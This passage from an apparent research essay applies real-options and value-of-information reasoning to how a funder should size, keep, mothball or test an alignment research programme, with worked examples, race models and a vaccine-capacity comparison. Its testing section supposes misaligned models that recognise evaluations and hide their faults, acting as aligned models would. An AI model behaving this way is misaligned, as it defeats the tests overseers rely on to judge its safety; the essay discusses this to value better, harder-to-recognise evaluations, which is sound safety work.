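| 12 | 11 | 40% | 78% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

With a ceiling, safety work first makes things worse and then much better. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes in total. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

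The strength of the objection depends on whether safety fears are holding AI companies back today. A commenter on Trammell's post saw no "meaningful restraint" in the industry. If companies are already going as fast as they can, extra safety can't speed them up, so the research is simply beneficial. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion for companies already at the limit of their performance. Trammell largely accepted the commenter's point for current systems but expected restraint to become more important once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

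*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) offers some support for the commenter. Participants in a simulated race often chose unsafe development even when the maximum private risk was 90%. If people take the fast option at almost any level of risk, safety research can't make them much less cautious. But the participants were playing a simplified game, and a company's directors have far more to lose.

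Evidence from other fields is mixed. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers offset much of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but Trammell acknowledges that many studies have found little or no such effect. Trammell still takes the effect seriously, partly because people would surely drive more carefully if a metal spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chest. He also notes that drivers may take years to notice that cars have become safer. The risk is lower until they adjust, which is one reason he expects the offset to be partial in most cases.

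Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the benefit of more productive safety research is lost when companies race faster in response. In his illustrative model, three companies race through the period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, that chance would fall to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases he tests with more productive safety research, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. The 75% starting point is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the size of this offset is only a rough guide.

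A funder can include the offset by reducing D. If faster releases cancel 30% of the benefit, the damage averted falls from $20bn to $14bn and the funder keeps $274m under the rule. If they cancel half, the funder keeps $232m. The case for a reserve disappears only if they cancel all of the benefit, and a larger offset would make the research harmful even if it were free. Gan's percentages apply to research that makes current systems safer. An idle reserve may speed up releases less, because it gives a company nothing to use in this year's product.

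The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (p(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe) warns of the opposite reaction, in which cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. As a remedy, it proposes safety rules that bind every company, which would also help with moral hazard. Guest and colleagues likewise recommend licensing for risky systems, and they expect public support for alignment research to remain highly beneficial with such measures in place.

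Funders can't issue licences, but they can choose work that gives companies less reason to take risks. Evaluations are a good choice, because a convincing demonstration that a model is dangerous tends to make its developer more careful. Guest and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether a technique will keep working on more capable systems. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose bad behaviour in 2023 alerted many people to the alignment problem while doing little harm. Existing methods could probably have corrected its behaviour, but that might have given people a false sense of security about its successors. A funder who keeps paying for research because today's models look safe has particular reason to want researchers to say when a technique may fail on more capable systems.

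## Valuing the right to wait before closing a programme

The sizing rule gives the share of a field to keep but treats every year alike. The funder in the keep-or-close example also has to choose when to close, and may do better to wait for more evidence. Economists found a way to value such waiting in the 1970s, while studying the loss of wilderness.

### Quasi-option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) analyse irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument in its simplest form. A planner can develop a tract of land now, develop it later or leave it alone. Development is permanent. The planner doesn't know which use will be worth more later,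 but will find out before having to choose again.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the land will later be worth either $100m or nothing if it stays wild, with equal chances, and $60m if it is developed. Wild land is worth $50m on average, so a planner who works only with averages develops it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have worked this way. A planner who waits can keep the land wild if it proves to be worth $100m and develop it otherwise, which yields $80m on average. The extra $20m is the *quasi-option value*. If the land's later value is A when wild and B when developed, then

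quasi-option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E is the average over everything the planner might learn. This is never negative, because a planner who has seen the facts can still make the choice that looked best beforehand. But waiting may cost more than it is worth. If immediate development would earn more than $20m before the facts come in, the planner should go ahead.

Fisher points out that the right to postpone is valuable only because the planner will learn something, and that the information is valuable only because the planner can still act on it. The OECD likewise treats uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as necessary conditions for this value. Risk aversion isn't one of them, so a risk-neutral funder should still count it.

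The argument is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Economists have disputed how far it extends to decisions about how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the argument applies more widely than many had thought, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

For an alignment funder, closing the programme is like developing the land because it is hard to undo, while waiting means continuing to fund the programme.

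### The keep-or-close example

This funder spends $300m a year on one alignment programme, or $6bn over 20 years. It thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard, in which case the full 20 years of work would save $50bn. If alignment is easy, the work saves nothing. The funder can't reopen the programme after closing it. The figures are invented, and the example ignores interest.

If the funder expects to learn nothing more, keeping the programme for 20 years is worth

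10% × $50bn − $6bn = −$1bn.

Closing the programme after two years is worth −$0.6bn, because the funder has spent the money and gets no benefit. Closing it now is worth zero, so that is the best choice.

Now suppose a decisive test will reveal after two years whether alignment is hard. The funder pays $0.6bn to keep the programme going until then. Nine times in ten the answer is that alignment is easy, and the programme closes. One time in ten it is hard, and the funder pays another $5.4bn to save $50bn, a gain of $44.6bn. Keeping the programme until the test is therefore worth

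−$0.6bn + 10% × $44.6bn = $3.86bn.

Without the test, a funder who kept the programme for two years would do best to close it then, for a value of −$0.6bn. The quasi-option value is the difference between $3.86bn and −$0.6bn, or $4.46bn.

*Investment under Uncertainty*, the 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, uses "option value" in another sense. It means the value of the best plan when the funder can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when it must decide now or never. In this example that is $3.86bn minus zero. Fisher argued that the two measures are equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they can differ. Here they differ by $0.6bn, the cost of keeping the programme until the test. They would match if keeping it for those two years were the best first step even without a test, but it isn't.

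Traeger also shows how to correct an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Closing now instead of never saves this funder $1bn, so the ordinary calculation favours closing. Under the corrected rule, the funder should close only if that saving exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being free to close later without having learned anything. That freedom is worth $0.4bn, the difference between losing $1bn over 20 years and losing $0.6bn over two. Adding the quasi-option value brings the total to $4.86bn, which is more than the $1bn saving, so the funder should keep the programme and wait.

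The programme is worth keeping at much lower credences if a test is coming. Without a test, spending the full $6bn is justified only if the funder's credence that alignment is hard is at least 12%. With a test two years away, a credence of 1.3% is enough to justify funding the programme until then. A funder whose credence had fallen to 2% after a run of good results should therefore keep paying until the test result is known.

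### What removes the value of waiting

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Value of keeping the programme | Value of closing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive test after two years | $3.86bn | $0 | Keep |
| Decisive test after ten years | $1.70bn | $0 | Keep |
| Decisive test after 17 years | −$0.19bn | $0 | Close |
| No informative test, close after two years | −$0.60bn | $0 | Close |
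| Funder continues whatever the result | −$1.00bn | $0 | Close |
| Test after two years, free restart after closing | $3.86bn | $4.46bn | Close, restart if needed |

Each year of delay in the test costs an expected $270m, which is the $300m annual budget times the 90% chance that alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, the funder would have spent the money anyway. A delay of about 16 years reduces the gain from waiting to zero. The quasi-option value is still $0.81bn with a 17-year wait, because a funder committed to keeping the programme would benefit from the test. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not by itself justify waiting.

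A test can also be too late because the danger arrives before the result. If companies will deploy the systems in question in year five, a result in year six can't help anyone prepare for them, so the funder has to decide as though there were no test. A test that sometimes gives the wrong answer is also worth less, though it may still be worth waiting for.

Wanting to keep options open is therefore not enough to justify a research budget. A programme officer who makes this argument should also be able to name the evidence the funder is waiting for, when it is expected and which result would lead to closure.

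### Whether programmes are easier to stop than to start

A funder who would continue the programme whatever the test found would lose $1bn on average, so closing now would be better. The forum comment raised this risk by arguing that paid staff can make a research programme hard to stop. The essayist, who had called stopping much easier than starting, accepted the comment as "very reasonable". If some safety research also makes companies more willing to release unsafe systems, as the essay argued, a programme kept open after it has served its purpose could do harm as well as waste money.

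A programme can be both slow to restart, which makes waiting before closing it more valuable, and hard to stop, which makes waiting less valuable.

Reluctance to close a programme isn't always self-interested. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that a series of investments is not a real option merely because it is made in steps. If exploration keeps turning up new things to do, there is no longer a clear point at which to abandon the project. Alignment research is prone to this. Suppose a team sets out to learn whether a training method makes models deceptive and finds that it doesn't, but notices that the models behave oddly in groups and asks for two more years to study that. The request may be a good one, but if every negative result leads to a new question, no result will ever be grounds for closing the programme.

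How much this matters depends on the stakes. Let c be the chance that the funder really does close the programme after a reassuring result. Each failure to close wastes $5.4bn, and reassuring results come up 90% of the time, so

value of keeping = $3.86bn − (1 − c) × $4.86bn.

This stays positive as long as c is above about 21%. A funder who always took five years to wind the programme down would lose $1.35bn of the $3.86bn, which still leaves waiting worthwhile. With $50bn at stake, even a rather weak-willed funder should therefore wait for the test.

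The commenter's objection is much stronger when less is at stake. If the research would save only $15bn, waiting for the test before deciding whether to close the programme is worth $0.36bn to a funder that is certain to act on the result. If there is more than about a 7% chance that the funder won't act, waiting is no longer worthwhile.

The funder can make closure more likely by deciding now what would count as a reassuring result and asking someone outside the programme to judge it. It can also promise staff a year's pay if the programme closes, or release the money in stages. Adner and Levinthal warn that such arrangements have a drawback, because an organisation that holds a project to its original purpose may make too little use of what it discovers. A reasonable compromise is to close the old programme on schedule and make any new idea the team has compete for money with everyone else's.

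### Why restart costs can justify running at a loss

If restarting were free, the funder in the example would close the programme at once, leave the test to somebody else and reopen only if alignment proved hard. That plan is worth $4.46bn, which is $0.6bn more than keeping the programme, because it saves that much in salaries and computing. It fails if the programme is the only one running the test. Otherwise, the funder should keep paying only if restarting would be expensive enough.

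Companies face the same problem when prices fall. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, models a firm that must pay both to open and to close, and whose selling price moves unpredictably. He treats the idle firm and the active firm as options on each other, because owning either one includes the right to switch to the other. In the solution, an idle firm opens when the price rises to a high trigger, and an active firm closes when it falls to a low one. Between the two triggers, an idle firm stays idle and an active firm stays open.

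A hypothetical mine costs $10m a year to run, $50m to open and $20m to close, and the interest rate is 5%. If prices never changed, the owner would open the mine if annual revenue were above $12.5m, enough to cover the running cost and the interest on the opening cost. Once it was open, the owner would close it if revenue fell below $9m, because closing would add $1m a year in interest on the closing cost. Dixit proves that uncertainty raises the opening threshold above $12.5m and lowers the closing threshold below $9m. In his numerical solutions, the gap between the two thresholds was significant even when the sunk costs were small.

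Most of the reasoning for the lower trigger fits in one comparison. By staying open for another year, the owner bears that year's loss. By closing, the owner risks having to pay to reopen if the price recovers. Leaving interest and closing costs aside, staying open is better when

this year's loss < chance of recovery × restart cost,

provided that a recovery would be worth reopening for. With a 30% chance of recovery and a restart cost of $10m, the owner should put up with losses of up to $3m a year.

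The same reasoning explains why uncertainty widens the range. Suppose the mine's total profits after this year have two equally likely outcomes that average −$2m, and restarting costs $10m. If the outcomes are −$1m and −$3m, the owner will never want to reopen and should accept no loss this year to stay open. If they are +$6m and −$10m, the average is the same, but staying open preserves a 50% chance of earning $6m, which justifies a loss of up to $3m this year. With outcomes of +$12m and −$16m, the limit rises to $5m. It then stops rising, because staying open can never save more than the restart cost.

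More uncertainty doesn't always mean more waiting. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that, in a broad class of cases, higher sunk costs tend to widen the range of conditions in which a firm waits, while the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty. It also finds that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks last longer. Likewise, an alignment funder should be quicker to close a programme if it thinks the good news about training will last, and slower if it expects the evidence to swing back and forth.

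Uncertainty is also a reason to delay opening a programme. Fisher borrows an example from Dixit and Pindyck in which a factory makes one widget a year forever. Suppose, using invented figures, that the factory costs $1,000 to build and a widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be permanently either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $100 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $295, so the owner should wait even though building now is profitable on average.

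Because of this gap between the triggers, a funder could sensibly keep running a programme that it would not start today. The gap also explains why, as Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis*, firms in practice can absorb operating losses for long periods before they leave. A funder that was merely being stubborn would look the same from outside, so one that cites Dixit for carrying on should be able to give a figure for the restart cost.

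### Mothballing, and keeping cash instead

When rates are low, owners of ships and drilling rigs often mothball them instead of running or scrapping them. They keep a small maintenance crew, reactivate the ship or rig if the market recovers, and scrap it otherwise. Mothballing makes sense when upkeep is much cheaper than operation and reactivation is much cheaper than buying a new one.

A mothballed research programme might keep a few senior researchers, the software and test models they maintain, and agreements with former staff to return if it restarts. This is harder to preserve than a rig, because a researcher who has spent two years on something else may not return, and the test models go out of date.

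Keeping the same money in the bank also gives the funder an option, since it can hire alignment researchers after a bad result or spend the money on something else after a good one. The next table compares the plans in the keep-or-close example, assuming that somebody else runs the decisive test. The restart cost includes the harm done while the programme restarts. The restart costs and the $60m-a-year upkeep are invented.

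| Plan for the two years before the test | Spending before the test | Restart cost if alignment is hard | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the researchers | $0.60bn | $0 | $3.86bn |
| Mothball the programme | $0.12bn | $2bn | $4.14bn |
| Close it and keep the cash | $0 | $10bn | $3.46bn |

Mothballing has the lowest expected cost on these figures. Holding only cash would be cheaper if starting again from nothing cost less than $3.2bn, and keeping everyone would be cheaper if restarting the mothballed programme cost more than $4.8bn. If the choice were only between the full programme and cash, the full programme would be cheaper once starting from nothing cost more than $6bn, because a 10% chance of paying $6bn equals the $0.6bn spent on keeping the programme.

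Almost all of a $6bn restart cost would be damage from delay, because recruiting for a programme that costs $300m a year would account for very little of it. At the sizing example's $20bn per unprepared year, less than four months of delay would cause that much damage. Keeping researchers employed is therefore better than holding cash when a bad result would leave little time to respond. Cash is better when the programme could be rebuilt before anyone needed its work, perhaps because AI agents could do much of the rebuilding.

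The case for holding cash is also stronger if the funder has other worries, because money can be spent on a pandemic, where a specialist in detecting deceptive models is of little use. The $0.6bn earns interest until it is spent, and there are published models of how much to save for later. But the money would buy less after a reversal, when companies and governments would be bidding for the same few hundred experienced people. AI company shares would be an especially poor way to hold the reserve, since credible evidence that alignment is hard could easily lower their price just when the funder needed to sell.

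### A race in which waiting loses its value

Real-options reasoning usually favours delay when a mistake would be serious and irreversible, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) explains why AI companies might not be cautious about deploying dangerous systems. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work people can.

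Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The player who deploys first is the leader and the other, the follower, receives a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player goes first if leading pays better than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Players will deploy once V exceeds

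I / ((1 − 2S)π),

however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, holding back can preserve the peace, so a more terrible war is a stronger deterrent. In Tan's race, holding back only lets the rival run the same risk and collect the prize.

As an invented example, suppose deployment costs $1tn, ruin would cost each player $10tn, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. A player will deploy once AGI is worth $2tn. At that value the leader expects to lose $5tn, and it doesn't break even until AGI is worth $12tn. Tan calls the range between $2tn and $12tn the "suicide region". Someone who counted both players' losses would wait until AGI was worth $22tn. If ruin cost each player $20tn instead, the leader's break-even value would rise to $22tn, but the players would still deploy at $2tn.

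The problem gets worse if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Each then believes it would benefit the public by going first, and a larger D makes both hurry.

Tan's remedies restore the value of waiting by changing the payoffs. A regulator could require a deposit that the leader forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate. A deposit of 2D would move the trigger to the socially best level. No player could post one that large, but Tan suggests that smaller deposits would still help. Another remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of it raises the trigger from $2tn to $22tn.

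The cancellation depends on the rival being ready to deploy an equally risky system immediately. If the rival is years behind, the leader can use the time to make its own system safer, and D matters again. Tan accepts this and suggests that reliable monitoring of a distant rival would let the leader slow down, at least until the rival caught up. The model also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment. Tan does not value the option to wait, leaving that for later work.

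None of this applies directly to a funder deciding whether to keep researchers. A company that waits to deploy may lose the prize to a competitor, whereas a funder that keeps a programme open pays its yearly cost, and no rival funder gains by closing first. The catastrophe term doesn't cancel for the funder either. Tan treats the speed of safety learning as fixed, so neither player can change π by stepping aside, but the research is meant to raise π. In the example, raising the chance of a safe system from 50% to 51% would cut each player's expected loss from ruin by $100bn, and the benefit would grow in proportion to D.

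A race still affects the funder's calculation, because companies may not pause after a reversal. In Tan's model, evidence that halved the chance of safety from 50% to 25% would raise the deployment trigger only from $2tn to $4tn, while the leader's break-even value would rise from $12tn to $34tn. A funder who expects companies to behave like this should assume a short warning time, which favours keeping researchers over cash. The funder should also allow for companies ignoring the researchers' findings. If this halved the savings in the keep-or-close example to $25bn, keeping the programme until the test would be worth $1.36bn instead of $3.86bn. If companies were likely to deploy before the two years were up, the test would come too late to justify keeping the programme.

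## Deciding how much to spend on testing whether alignment is easy

Waiting was worthwhile in the keep-or-close example because a decisive test was due in two years. Real tests are sometimes wrong, and more accurate ones cost more. Before paying for a test, the funder needs to know what it is worth, which depends on both its accuracy and the decision it will inform.

### What information is worth

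Ronald Howard defined the value of information in the 1960s. As *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) restates his definition, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most a decision maker would pay to learn an uncertain fact before acting. For a risk-neutral funder this is

EVPI = E[max V] − max E[V].

V is the value of an action, max picks the best action, and E averages over everything that might be true. The formula has the same form as the one for quasi-option value, because both measure the gain from choosing after learning instead of before.

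Economists measure the value of an imperfect test by its expected value of sample information (EVSI). To calculate it, the funder works out what it would believe after each possible result, finds the best action for each, and averages the values of those actions. It then subtracts the value of the best action without the test. An imperfect test can never be worth more than a perfect one, so the EVPI puts a ceiling on its value. For this reason, *Beyond expected values* (2023) recommends calculating the EVPI even when the planned measurements are far from perfect.

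A test is worth nothing if every possible result leads to the same decision. The lecture notes for University of Illinois' *ECE 307* describe an investor who already prefers a high-risk stock. An expert who correctly predicts a rising market leaves that choice unchanged, so only the chance of hearing the opposite could make the expert worth paying. The same is true in public health. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, model a policy that halves particle pollution from transport and estimate that it would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. A city that would adopt the policy to prevent 50 strokes has almost nothing to gain from a better study, while a city that would need to prevent 450 could gain a lot. (The two thresholds are invented.)

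### One perfect test and two imperfect ones

The funder in the keep-or-close example sees a 10% chance that its $6bn programme would save $50bn, and without a test would do best to close it, for a value of zero. An immediate perfect test would lead the funder to keep the programme in the one case in ten where that gains $44bn, and to close it otherwise. The test is therefore worth

10% × $44bn = $4.4bn.

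With the same test run two years later, the programme was worth $3.86bn, which is $0.54bn less than with the test run now. That difference is the expected cost of running the programme for two years when alignment turns out to be easy. It is also the most the funder should pay to get the answer now instead of in two years.

Now suppose the test catches 60% of hard cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of easy ones. In 1,000 imagined cases, alignment is hard in 100, and the test catches 60 of them. It also raises 45 false alarms among the 900 easy cases. Bayes' rule gives the chance that alignment is hard after an alarm:

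60 / (60 + 45) = 57%.

After an alarm, keeping the programme is worth 57% × $50bn − $6bn, or about $22.6bn. An alarm occurs 10.5% of the time, so the test is worth 10.5% × $22.6bn = $2.37bn. After an all-clear, the chance that alignment is hard falls to 40 in 895, or 4.5%, and the funder closes the programme.

Recent models often suspect a test. If misaligned ones hide their faults when they do, and the test catches only 10% of hard cases with the same false alarms, the chance that alignment is hard after an alarm is

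10 / (10 + 45) = 18%.

After an alarm, keeping the programme is worth about $3.1bn. Alarms occur 5.5% of the time, so the test is worth only $0.17bn, less than a tenth of its value when models do not recognise the test.

A shortcut gives the same answers. If the test catches a share r of hard cases and raises false alarms in a share f of easy ones, its value in billions of dollars is

4.4r − 5.4f,

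or zero if that is negative, because the funder can always ignore the test. The first term is the gain from keeping a useful programme, and the second is the waste from keeping a useless one. With false alarms at 5%, a test that catches less than about 6% of hard cases is worthless.

A recognisable test also weakens the case for waiting. Suppose the funder has to keep the programme running for two years before it can run the test. Waiting is worth $1.83bn if the test catches 60% of hard cases. If the test catches 10%, waiting loses $0.40bn on average, so the funder should close the programme now.

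### How the value depends on what the funder already believes

A test is worth most to a funder near 12%, the credence at which the programme becomes worth keeping without one.

| Credence that alignment is hard | Choice without a test | Perfect test | Test that catches 60% | Test that catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Close | $0.88bn | $0.23bn | $0 |
| 5% | Close | $2.20bn | $1.04bn | $0 |
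| 10% | Close | $4.40bn | $2.37bn | $0.17bn |
| 12% | Either | $5.28bn | $2.90bn | $0.26bn |
| 20% | Keep | $4.80bn | $1.04bn | $0 |
| 30% | Keep | $4.20bn | $0 | $0 |

Someone at 50% is more uncertain than someone at 12%, but would pay only $3bn for a perfect test. In the bottom row, a funder at 30% gets no value from a test that catches 60% of hard cases, because an all-clear would still leave its credence at 15%, and it would keep the programme anyway. A more worried funder needs a better test before an all-clear would change its decision.

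The funder could also try to learn how much the programme would save if alignment is hard. *Value of Information* (2017) defines the expected value of partial perfect information, which is what a decision maker can expect to gain from learning one uncertain quantity exactly. Suppose the funder thinks savings of $20bn and $80bn are equally likely, instead of being sure of $50bn. Learning which is right would be worth $1bn, because at $80bn the programme is worth keeping even without a test of hardness. But learning both facts is worth $4.4bn, no more than learning only whether alignment is hard. Once the funder knows alignment is hard, it would keep the programme at either figure, since even savings of $20bn leave $14bn after costs. The values of the two tests therefore can't be added together, and in this example the funder should pay for the test of hardness first.

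### Better tests before more results

At the funder's 10% credence, catching one more percentage point of hard cases is worth $44m, and lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point is worth $54m. These values suggest how to handle a test that models recognise as a test.

Suppose that in ten of every 11 hard cases the model recognises the test and behaves exactly as an aligned model would. The test still catches 60% of the remaining cases and raises accidental alarms in 5% of the other ten, so it raises an alarm in 10% of hard cases overall, as in the example. Repeating the test removes the effect of accidental alarms, but it can reveal at most one hard case in 11. However many times the funder repeats the test, the results are worth at most $4.4bn ÷ 11, or $0.40bn. A single run of a version that models can't recognise is worth $2.37bn.

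Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing the study with the greatest expected net benefit, which is the study's value minus its cost. The next table applies this rule to four testing plans, with invented costs.

| Plan | Hard cases caught | False alarms | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable test, one run | 10% | 5% | $0.17bn | $0.02bn | $0.15bn |
| Recognisable test, many runs | 9% | 0% | $0.40bn | $0.20bn | $0.20bn |
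| Test that models don't recognise | 60% | 5% | $2.37bn | $0.30bn | $2.07bn |
| More thorough version of the same | 75% | 5% | $3.03bn | $1.20bn | $1.83bn |

The third plan is best. The fourth catches more hard cases, but this adds $0.66bn of value and costs another $0.9bn. The funder should stop improving the test when the next improvement would cost more than the value it adds.

A funder should therefore protect research that makes tests trustworthy before research that only produces more results of the same kind. The first kind includes making test environments hard to tell apart from real use, and looking inside models for signs that recognising a possible test changed their behaviour. Another hundred automated audits of the usual design would add much less, although they are cheaper and produce more publications.

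Some of that research also provides numbers for the calculation. Researchers can estimate what share of hard cases a test catches by running it on models they have deliberately misaligned, and estimate its false alarm rate by running it on models without a planted fault. If auditors find six of ten planted faults, 60% is a reasonable first guess for the share caught, but it is probably too high because planted faults may be easier to find than ones that training produced by accident.

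The $2.37bn reflects only this funder's decision. In health research, Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect. A published result about alignment could likewise change the plans of other funders, companies and governments, which raises its value to society. Someone else might therefore pay for the test, so the funder should check before commissioning its own.

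### A calculation about AI timelines

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) reports a related calculation for AGI timelines. Cook found the best spending schedule for each of two forecasts, a "short" one with a median date of 2027 and a "medium" one with a median of 2039. Cook then calculated how much better a funder does by switching schedules after changing forecasts than by keeping the old schedule. Cook measured success by the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for later arrival.

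Correcting a funder's mistaken near-certainty about timelines made a large difference. Cook's summary reports a 40% gain for a funder who went from almost sure of medium timelines to almost sure of short ones, and a 20% gain for the opposite correction. These gains are proportional, so a 40% gain would raise a 10% chance of success to 14%. The analysis further down the post reverses the order, with larger gains for people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, because they spend quickly and give up the growth that saving would have brought. The rough size of the gains is therefore more reliable than their order, and all of them rest on Cook's own guesses about the inputs.

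Small changes in credence mattered much less. Cook found little or no gain when a credence moved by less than ten percentage points, and even raising the credence in short timelines from 40% to 60% hardly changed the best schedule.

The 40% is the gain once the correction has happened, so it overstates what a funder should expect from research on timelines. The funders who would gain most from a correction are also the least likely to expect one. A funder who is 95% sure of medium timelines gives short ones at most a 5% chance. By the p/c limit, its chance of ever becoming 95% sure of short timelines is at most about 5%, so its expected gain is at most about 2% (5% times 40%).

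The sizing example gives a similar result. Suppose its funder thinks the yearly chance of a reversal is equally likely to be 1.5% or 4.5%, and could learn which is right. It would then keep $232m of research at the lower rate or $361m at the higher one, instead of $317m. But the average saving would be only about $17m a year, or 4% of its total yearly cost, because total cost changes little when the budget is close to the best one. A test is worth far more when it might reveal a large error than when it would only refine an estimate.

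### Whether measuring difficulty should come first

Some people think measuring how hard alignment is should be the top research priority, ahead of work on new methods, because experts disagree so widely about it. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, and Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. A funder's plans would look very different depending on which of them is right.

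Finding out whether a problem is hard may be easier than solving it. Researchers who disagree about whether alignment is easy could turn their intuitions into predictions about existing systems and test them. For instance, if alignment is hard because training produces deceptive models, researchers might be able to produce the same deception in a small model long before anyone knows how to prevent it in a large one.

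The answer would also change what people should do. Herd wrote in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that people must shut AI development down if alignment is very hard, and should mainly work on alignment if it is less hard, though a reply disputed that the choice follows so neatly. If alignment is easy, companies have commercial reasons to do most of the remaining work. If it is very hard and time is short, nobody will finish the work, so researchers can help most by discovering this quickly and showing it convincingly enough that governments and companies agree to stop AI development. In both cases, measuring the difficulty does more good than developing another method.

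The argument is weakest between those extremes, where alignment is hard but research can solve it in time. The keep-or-close example assumes this case, and the test is worth $4.4bn there only because a programme exists that can save $50bn. If the funder had already permanently closed the programme, the test would be worth nothing to that funder. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the abilities to make AI safer, to judge the risk and to hold development back. Better judgement of the risk helps mainly through the other two, so a funder that cut both to pay for measurement would have little use for the results.

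Measurement also matters only to people whose plans it could change. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken at face value, this makes a convincing test very valuable. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, already wants a pause as soon as possible, so evidence that alignment is hard would only confirm his advice. Only convincing evidence that alignment is easy could change it.

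People sometimes change their plans in response to arguments, without any new experiment. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged and revised statements on where money and effort should go, and their positions moved much closer together. Agreement between two people doesn't make them right, but a structured debate costs almost nothing compared with a $300m programme, so a funder could try one first.

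### What today's systems can reveal

The main objection to measuring alignment's difficulty now is that tests on current models may be weak evidence about far more capable ones. One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that nobody could verify a clever alignment method by testing it on AIs "too stupid to kill us if the cleverness failed". Hubinger also thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme.

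The objection lowers the value of testing but doesn't eliminate it. If half of all hard cases would show up only in much more capable systems, a test that was perfect on today's models would be worth $2.2bn to the funder instead of $4.4bn. If the share were nine-tenths, it would still be worth $0.44bn, more than the recognisable test at its best.

But the objection weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If researchers clearly demonstrate a failure in a current model and have reason to expect it in more capable ones, the funder can act on it even if many others remain hidden. An all-clear rules out only the failures that today's models could have shown. For the funder at 30%, a test with no false alarms would have to catch more than about 68% of all hard cases, including those that appear only in future systems, for an all-clear to justify closing the programme. No test on current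 models is likely to meet that standard if the objection is even half right.

Researchers sometimes try to get around this by starting with easier problems, moving to harder ones, and watching how quickly they progress. This is informative if the harder problems resemble the easier ones, but it would mislead if the harder problems required an idea researchers didn't have, or if the methods worked only because people could still check the results. Running the same test on successively more capable models is better evidence, because a failure that gets worse as models become more capable gives some warning, though a sudden change could still come after the last model tested.

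Hubinger argued that alignment research is critical for producing evidence that the hard problems are real. A commenter replied that it is just as important for showing that they are not, since "good experiments can say both yes and no". Before paying for a test, a funder can ask the researchers to write down the results they might see and how likely each would be if alignment were easy and if it were hard. If no result would move the funder's credence across 12%, the money should go to a different test.

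## Checking the result against published spending models

Under the sizing rule, the funder with a $500m alignment budget keeps 63% of it. Most of the inputs behind that figure are invented, so the funder should get an outside check before acting on it. No published model covers exactly the same question, but four are close enough to compare. They deal with idle vaccine factories, the timing of AI safety work, the speed at which donors should spend, and the division of an AI company's computing power.

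### Vaccine factories on standby

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) compares two ways to supply vaccines in the next serious pandemic. The world can expand production once the pandemic starts, as it did in 2020, or it can spend $60bn on extra capacity now and about $5bn a year to maintain it. With the extra capacity, the world could vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if it waited. The expected net gain from investing now is $504bn.

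Detectable epidemics occurred in seven of the most recent 20 years. Based on data going back to 1600, an epidemic has about a 2.7% chance of being at least as deadly as Covid-19. Multiplying 7/20 by 2.7% gives a roughly 1% chance of such a pandemic each year.

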